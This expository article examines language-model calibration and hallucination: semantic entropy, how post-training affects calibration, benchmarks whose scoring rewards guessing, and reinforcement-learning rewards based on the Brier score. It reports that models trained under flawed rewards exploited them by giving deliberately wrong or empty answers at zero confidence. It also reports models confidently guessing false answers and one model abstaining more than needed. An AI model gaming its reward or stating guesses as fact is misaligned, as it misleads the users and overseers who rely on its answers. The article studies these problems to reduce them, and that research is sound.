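Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence in free-text answers by sampling repeatedly and grouping the samples by meaning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure for open-ended questions.

The same groups give another measure, semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations. If π(k) is the share of answers with meaning k, then

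semantic entropy = −Σ π(k) log₂ π(k), summed over all meanings k

If every answer means Paris, the entropy is 0 bits, even if the wording varies. If 70 percent of the answers mean Paris, 20 percent Lyon and 10 percent Marseille, the entropy is about 1.2 bits. Ten equally common meanings give 3.3 bits. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, because guesses tend to change between attempts.

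Semantic entropy helps discriminate between right and wrong answers by ranking questions by how much a model's answers vary. But an entropy of, say, 1.2 bits is not a probability of being wrong, so its calibration can't be assessed until it is converted into one. Like any measure based on agreement, semantic entropy also can't detect errors that a model repeats every time. If a model has learned a popular myth, its answers to a question about that myth could have zero entropy and all be wrong.

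### How base models become calibrated about meanings

Developers train a base model to predict tokens, and nothing in that training groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious that sampled answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how calibration could arise anyway. Their argument, like Kalai and colleagues' argument about δ, is that a simple change would lower a miscalibrated model's loss. If a model gives its most likely answers 70 percent of the time but they are right only 60 percent of the time, making every wording of those answers somewhat less likely would lower the loss.

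Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration with respect to meanings if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence in its most probable answer can lower its loss. One such adjustment would lower that confidence to 60 percent wherever it was 70 percent.

But a language model can only make the adjustment one token at a time. An answer that begins with "The" might go on to name Paris or Lyon. To make Paris less likely overall, the model has to adjust the probabilities of the first token according to where each beginning is likely to lead. It therefore needs an estimate of its final answer before it has written anything. The estimate has to be correct about what the model will write, but not about the world. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates at every point in its answer needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment.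 They have only partial proofs that training finds these improvements, so the full explanation remains a conjecture with experimental support.

The conjecture leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning may break this calibration, because it maximises a reward instead of minimising the loss on real text. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, may also break it, since a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

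### What instruction tuning and reasoning did

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. The models included the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each model had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after chain-of-thought reasoning. For each question, they drew 50 samples and compared the share that expressed the most common meaning with whether that meaning was correct.

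Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than others. This test is the closest anyone has come to measuring completion calibration in real models, because it measures confidence by how often a model produces a piece of information. But it checks only the most common answer to each question, while the theorem's false statements are mostly spread over a very large number of improbable completions, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday.

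Many of the instruction-tuned models, which had been trained further to follow instructions, were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. To find out which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one people preferred. These results fit the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as the original training and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the theory doesn't rule out that a model trained for reward could be calibrated.

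Base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but underconfident when they used chain-of-thought reasoning first. If a model reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 attempts at each problem and makes various mistakes in the other 40, its most common answer is always right, but that answer's share is only 60 percent. Accuracy is then 100 percent and confidence 60 percent. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

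To test the proposed cause more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each final answer. The models whose answers this component predicted well were also better calibrated. Because the test needs no answer key, researchers could in principle use it to predict whether a base model will be calibrated on a new type of question.

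### Overconfidence through consistency

Training that rewards right answers can make sampled answers overconfident because it pushes a model to give its most likely answer every time. This change is sensible, just as a good predictor always calls heads in Wagner and Abend's example of a biased coin. But if the most likely answer is right 60 percent of the time, all the samples still agree, so the measured confidence is 100 percent and the ECE is 0.40.

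As with the coin, giving up calibration here reduces false answers from 48 to 40 percent. On strangers' birthdays, the same change only raises the measured confidence from 1/365 to 100 percent, and the model is wrong as often as before. A loss of confidence calibration after post-training therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped guessing about arbitrary facts, since it may only be guessing more consistently.

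### Newer measurements

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They obtained confidence in four ways and measured it for all four options of each question, including the wrong ones. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

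| Source of confidence | Base model | Instruction-tuned model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Printed percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Printed phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Instruction tuning made the letter probabilities of all six models worse calibrated. The ECE of the larger Llama model rose from 0.06 to 0.11, and that of the smaller Gemma model rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Average accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent, but every model's Brier score got worse, so by this measure the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

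The high figures for printed confidence might be lower if each model had rated only the answer it chose. Letter probabilities for one question can't add up to more than 100 percent, but a model that rates each option separately can give all four a 95 percent chance of being right. Since only one option in four is right, that alone would give an ECE of 0.70. The table still shows that the good calibration of base models doesn't extend to the numbers they print.

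The chat format, which developers usually introduce during post-training, marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. It contributed little to the increase in the ECE of the letter probabilities. Of the total increase of 0.16, 0.13 was already present when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the tuned models without the format. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that a base model usually can't distinguish its own words from anyone else's. The chat format supplies that information. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, the tuned models' average confidence was 16 points higher by P(True) and 27 points higher on the scale of phrases.

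The experiment uses finished models, so it doesn't identify which stage of post-training harms calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) addresses this with a theoretical analysis and experiments on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, it concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning favour calibration, while DPO and common forms of reinforcement learning degrade it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that attributes the harm to instruction tuning itself and to synthetic training data. Imitating example responses should preserve calibration on text like those examples, but there is less reason to expect this if the examples confidently state facts the model never learned.

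Later work also casts doubt on how easily adjusting the temperature can restore calibration. Jin and colleagues report that a temperature fitted to one dataset often fails on another, whereas Kadavath and colleagues needed only one temperature for three tests. Some models also give one answer nearly all the probability, which leaves little to adjust. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7 percent of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 45.7 percent. Any correction based only on that number has to treat all these answers alike, although some may be much less reliable than others.

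Post-training can produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Scale, a company that runs AI benchmarks, asked several OpenAI reasoning models to state their confidence on GSM8K. The model o3 was right on about 97 percent of the problems but stated an average confidence of 84 percent. Three related models with almost the same accuracy stated 99 or 100 percent. The problems are too easy to reveal much overconfidence, because the average confidence of a model that is right 97 percent of the time can be at most 3 points too high.

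Post-training still harmed calibration in the open models that researchers tested in 2026. But those models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies seldom release the base versions of their most capable systems, so outsiders can't compare the leading assistants' calibration before and after post-training.

### A default refusal

Greater consistency can't prevent false statements about arbitrary facts. To avoid them, an assistant has to move probability from unseen statements to other responses, most obviously abstentions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to become active for a particular topic or function. They then strengthened or suppressed individual features to see how the response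 changed.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when the model responds as an assistant and leads it to decline. If the question mentions a familiar name, features associated with known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

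The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, so the model produced a plausible title even though it couldn't recall one of his papers.

Interventions like the one on Batkin are better evidence of a cause than correlations are. But the study examined a small number of prompts in one model, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They didn't measure calibration in any sense.

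Still, the mechanism shows how an assistant can avoid false statements by departing from its base model's completions. Where a base model would make up an unknown person's birthday, the assistant moves most of that probability to a refusal, which is the kind of departure from completion calibration that the theory requires. When the name is familiar, the assistant answers much as a base model would. Familiarity with a name is only a rough substitute for knowing a particular fact about the person, so such an assistant would probably make many of its false statements about obscure details of well-known people.

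## Benchmark results and the reward for guessing

Post-training can teach assistants to decline to answer, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues, whose proof about pretraining explains where false statements come from, argue separately that such statements persist after post-training because benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, reward guessing. Developers compare models largely by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count only right answers. A model that guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know.

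### Why a guess never loses marks

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a guess has probability q of being right, it earns q points on average. Since q can't be negative, abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that if the correct answer is among a finite number of plausible responses, the best guess is strictly better than abstaining, however little the model knows. This is because at least one of those responses must have a positive probability of being right.

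Suppose a benchmark consists of questions about the birthdays of 10,000 strangers. A model that guesses will get about 27 right and make about 9,973 false statements, while a model that abstains will get none right but make no false statements. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts the guesser ahead, 0.27 percent to 0, and doesn't report its false statements.

A model can do well under this rule without knowing how likely it is to be right, because the best policy is the same at every level of confidence. If wrong answers lose points, the best policy depends on how likely the model is to be right.

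### Penalties and thresholds

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0. An answer with probability q of being right now earns q − (1 − q)L on average. If the penalty is L = t/(1 − t) for some threshold t below 1, this becomes

expected score = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so answering pays only when q is greater than t. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

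| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. With t = 0.75, the possible scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scale with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues prefer the version with partial credit because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75 percent of the marks, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75 percent sure.

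Confidence calibration matters under these rules. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in answers that are right only 60 percent of the time. At a penalty of 3, its confidence would imply an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, but it would actually lose 0.6. Discrimination also matters. If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 60 percent, it would be calibrated, but it would abstain on every question, including those it was almost certain to get right.

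Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, and they call such a question an open rubric. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. If the rule is hidden, a cautious model scores better under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so no model is best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the rule is stated, one model can be best under every penalty.

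They also want developers to add these rules to existing benchmarks, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect when many other tests reward guessing. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) instead proposes scoring how a model spreads its belief over all possible responses, including abstention, rather than grading a single answer.

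Open rubrics have a practical weakness, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question. An assistant usually has to work out for itself that a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A test that states the penalty doesn't measure that ability. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also gives a model no credit for saying "I would guess".

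### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions.

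The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know". The instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations. Automated graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which can further reward guessing.

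The survey covers famous benchmarks rather than a random sample. It includes a leaderboard from HELM, a project with hundreds of tests, and some HELM tests outside that leaderboard reward abstention. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb, where the correct answer is that it doesn't know.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70 percent for most models in the survey period. Calibration error can't be used as a hallucination rate, because a model can be calibrated and almost always wrong, as when it guesses strangers' birthdays with suitably low confidence. Kalai and colleagues add that a model that answered every question correctly with 0 percent confidence would never hallucinate but would have a calibration error of 100 percent.

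Benchmarks that penalise errors have become more prominent since the survey. Kalai and colleagues quoted a statement in the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain traction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, included it as one of ten parts in the September 2026 version of its general Intelligence Index. The *Nature* paper notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues' description of the field in 2025 is therefore somewhat out of date, although accuracy still carries most of the weight in the Intelligence Index, where only one of the ten tests is penalised.

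### Two small OpenAI models

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues use them in their summary for OpenAI's website to compare o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, the small reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. The first three columns below give the percentages they report, and the others give the resulting score per 100 questions at each penalty.

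| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy of o4-mini is slightly higher than the newer model's. For every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, which gave it 2 more correct answers and 49 more errors. If a correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the ranking, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who hardly minds false answers.

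Both models score below zero with a penalty of even one point per wrong answer, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, was right on only 46 percent of the questions it answered, so it would have lost more points than it gained. However, the questions came without a scoring rule, so the negative scores don't show that either model failed to follow one.

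For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran the two models again, with and without telling them that only correct answers would earn credit. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent of the questions and wrong on 20.8 percent, while o4-mini was right on 20.6 percent and wrong on 76.8 percent. With it, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 percent. This suggests that o4-mini had led on accuracy only because it guessed more often.

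The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini had abstained mostly on questions it couldn't answer. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6, so it got roughly one in eleven of the extra answers right, compared with 43 percent of those it had given voluntarily. The calculation is rough, because the instruction may also have changed some answers the model would have given anyway, but the difference between the two rates is large.

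### Four models and a consistency check

The paper's main experiment tested whether a simple way of reducing hallucination would look worthwhile to a developer. It used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. (The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so the exact OpenAI model is uncertain.)

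In this method, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". Like semantic entropy, this method misses errors that the model repeats.

Kalai and colleagues first gave the models the questions without saying how they would score the answers. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, since the score at a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

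| Model | Right without the check | Right with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors. It also removed some correct answers, because a model that is right on one attempt may be wrong on the next. Accuracy fell by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might well reject the method, even though every model's score improved when a point was subtracted for each error.

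Next, they told the models how many marks an abstention would earn. At a penalty of 1, the average scores were as follows:

| Model | Rule not stated, no check | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated, no check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

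Stating the rule helped every model, and the check helped further. But for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check alone helped more than the rule alone. Disagreement between these two models' answers evidently provided information about their reliability that the models didn't fully use when deciding whether to abstain.

With open rubrics, the check also raised accuracy by one or two points when errors carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. But the method was different in this condition because abstaining would have been pointless. When its two answers disagreed, the model chose the better one instead of withholding both. The gain shows that a second attempt can improve a guess, so it doesn't contradict the argument that abstaining lowers accuracy under right-or-wrong scoring.

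Stating the rule also changed how knowledgeable the models appeared. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5. When the prompt told both to make their best guess, the gap shrank to 4 points, because Claude had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. If a benchmark ranks models by accuracy but doesn't tell them that, the ranking partly reflects how willing they are to guess.

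At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. Each would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question. A model scores below zero at a penalty of L exactly when the share of its answers that are right is less than L/(1 + L), so fewer than 75 percent of each model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 percent at a penalty of 9.

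### Leaders when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience, a more recent benchmark, consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39 percent each. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rates.

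"Hallucination rate" here means the share of a model's failures to answer correctly that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or abstentions. GPT-5 failed to answer 61 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly. Grok 4, with a hallucination rate of 64 percent, answered about 39 percent wrongly.

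Jackson and colleagues describe models with low hallucination rates as having strong calibration, which gives the word another meaning. A model could get a rate of zero by refusing every question, whatever its confidence. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test in August 2026, at 1 percent. But a model can know little and still abstain well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

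The most accurate models have generally not been the ones that abstained most reliably. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57 percent, but two versions of Grok 4.20 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the three lowest hallucination rates, between 17 and 25 percent. The pattern continues in the latest standings, which use *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of the benchmark that omits questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68 percent, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent.

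These figures determine roughly how often each model was right and wrong. Fable's net score implies that 22 percent of its answers were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. For Carbon, if x is the percentage right, then x − 0.11(100 − x) = 54, so x is about 58.6. The same answers can then be scored at other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
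|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 17 |

Fable is the better choice when the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer, and Carbon is better when the penalty is larger. Carbon scored above zero at a penalty of 9. In the February 2026 results of the *Nature* experiment, all four models scored below zero at that penalty, even though they were told the rule. The questions and instructions differed, so the comparison doesn't measure progress, but Carbon's result shows that a model can answer more than half of a hard test and get about 93 percent of those answers right.

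Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48 percent of the questions correctly. It may well be too cautious for a penalty of 1, where a model gains points by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The net score combines knowledge with judgement about when to answer, and neither a high net score nor a low hallucination rate shows that a model chooses the right level of confidence at which to answer.

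### Whether benchmarks are to blame

Right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing the best policy on a test, but it is harder to show that this is why assistants guess. A model has no access to its leaderboard position, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They propose that evaluations contribute indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, and so keep whatever produces more right answers.

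The consistency experiment supports one step of this explanation, because its method reduces false answers but would look harmful on an accuracy leaderboard. The experiment doesn't show that any company has rejected such a method for that reason. Showing that would require evidence about companies' decisions, which neither the benchmark survey nor the scoring argument provides.

Some developers have accepted lower accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5's mini model although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers than its most accurate competitor. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since early models, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, even though most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. This suggests that the reward for guessing is a pressure developers can resist and doesn't force models to hallucinate.

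Training rewards can encourage guessing more directly than benchmarks do. If reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so the model will learn to guess whether or not anyone publishes its scores. Changing a leaderboard would help only if it led developers to change that reward, and researchers have tried changing the reward in separate experiments. Users' dislike of abstention may also encourage guessing. A base model already fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses, so some guessing may remain because post-training hasn't removed it.

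The incentive account also predicts that models should behave differently when the prompt states different incentives, and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues report that the models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63 percent to 1.5 percent when it was prompted to guess. But behavioural calibration requires more than a shift in the right direction, and the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that the four models often answered when their chance of being right was below the threshold.

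This may be because the models were too confident in their answers, or because they had reasonable estimates of their confidence but failed to act on them. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations. A better scoring rule would give developers a reason to fix either problem, but it wouldn't fix overconfidence by itself, since a model that is sure of a wrong answer will give it however large the penalty.

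### Web search

An assistant that can look facts up needs to guess less often. If a stranger's birthday is missing from its training data but appears on a web page, the limits on what a model can learn in training no longer matter for that question. Search can therefore prevent many false answers without making the assistant abstain more often.

Kalai and colleagues note that the scoring argument applies to any model, including one that uses search. Suppose an assistant finds the answers to 950 of 1,000 questions and has a 4 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 50, its accuracy is 95 percent. If it guesses, it gets about 2 more right and 48 wrong, and its accuracy rises to 95.2 percent. The gain is small because few uncertain questions remain, but the score still gives no advantage to abstaining.

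An assistant with a search tool also has to decide when to use it. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three made one up without searching the web. A model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to look it up, so poor confidence calibration can make search less useful. This is why Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with search tools, since they can pass on the questions they can't answer.

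On a demanding test that included web search, the strongest system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a hallucination rate of about 30 percent, and models still often made false claims about the content of their sources. Search also does little to prevent mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Some questions have no answer on the web, because the fact was never published (a person's birthday, for example), the records disagree, or the question is too vague. Even a perfect search tool can't raise accuracy on such questions to 100 percent, so an assistant must be able to say that it doesn't know if it is to avoid false answers.

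## Training experiments that reward calibrated answers

Since 2025, several groups have changed the rewards in reinforcement learning to test whether a model can learn both to state its confidence accurately and to make fewer false statements. Accurate confidence has proved easier to teach. A suitable reward makes a model's stated confidence much better calibrated, with little or no loss of accuracy, but the model may still answer every question. False answers become rarer only if the model, or a program that reads its confidence, withholds the doubtful ones.

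### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a model believes its answer has probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. If it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is p regardless of q. The model can state 100 percent every time without lowering its expected reward, so this reward doesn't train it to state its confidence accurately.

A developer can change this by subtracting the Brier score. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

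p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. Since (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, the expected penalty is lowest when the model prints the probability it actually assigns. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. If p is 70 percent, for example, the expected penalty is 0.21 for printing 70 percent, 0.25 for 50 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent.

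The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome, the same model would lose an average of 0.42 by printing 70 percent and only 0.30 by printing 100 percent, so it would learn to overstate its confidence.

The derivation is about what a model believes, but training scores the model on whether its answers are right. When about 70 percent of a large set of answers are right, the model scores highest by stating 70 percent confidence in them. Confidence calibration is this match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

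### Why the reward must still pay for right answers

If a developer trains a model with the Brier penalty alone, the model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and accuracy were both zero.

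Their own method keeps the point for a right answer. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

If a model reports its true confidence p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honest attempt with some chance of success.

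Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded and the payment for a right answer is large enough. The logarithmic score fails this condition. It is proper, but its penalty, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, has no upper limit. The expected rewards for a model that prints its true belief are:

| Chance that the best answer is right | With the Brier penalty | With the logarithmic penalty | Deliberate error with confidence 0 |
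|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a deliberate error earns more reward than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. To test this, Damani and colleagues trained models on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five earlier draws and had to predict the next, but it could also give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave −1 nearly every time and never predicted a draw correctly. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't default to deliberate errors, although it was slightly less accurate, so models don't always exploit a loophole in their reward.

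### Results with a calibration reward

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, reason about a question, answer it, discuss what might be wrong with the answer and then state its confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards.

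| Training | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
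| Mathematics, with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The first three rows give results on HotpotQA and the average over six other datasets, and the last three give averages over three mathematics datasets and five others. In both cases the Brier penalty greatly improved calibration and barely affected accuracy in the training domain. Discrimination improved too. The model trained on HotpotQA for correctness alone printed a confidence above 90 percent almost every time, and its AUROC was 0.50 (chance level), compared with 0.69 with the Brier penalty.

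The average for other domains combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. The version trained on HotpotQA with the penalty was right 12 percent of the time on SimpleQA, so its ECE of 0.34 there must come mostly from overconfidence. On the much easier CommonsenseQA, it was right 91 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. The model may have carried over a middling level of confidence from its training questions, of which it could answer slightly under half. If so, it had partly learned how hard those questions were, which was of little use on other datasets.

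The gains also varied by model. The penalty reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B. An alternative is to train the model for correctness alone and use a separate classifier to assess its answers. This came close to the new method in the training domain, and on mathematics it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it requires running a second large model, and it usually did worse on unfamiliar questions.

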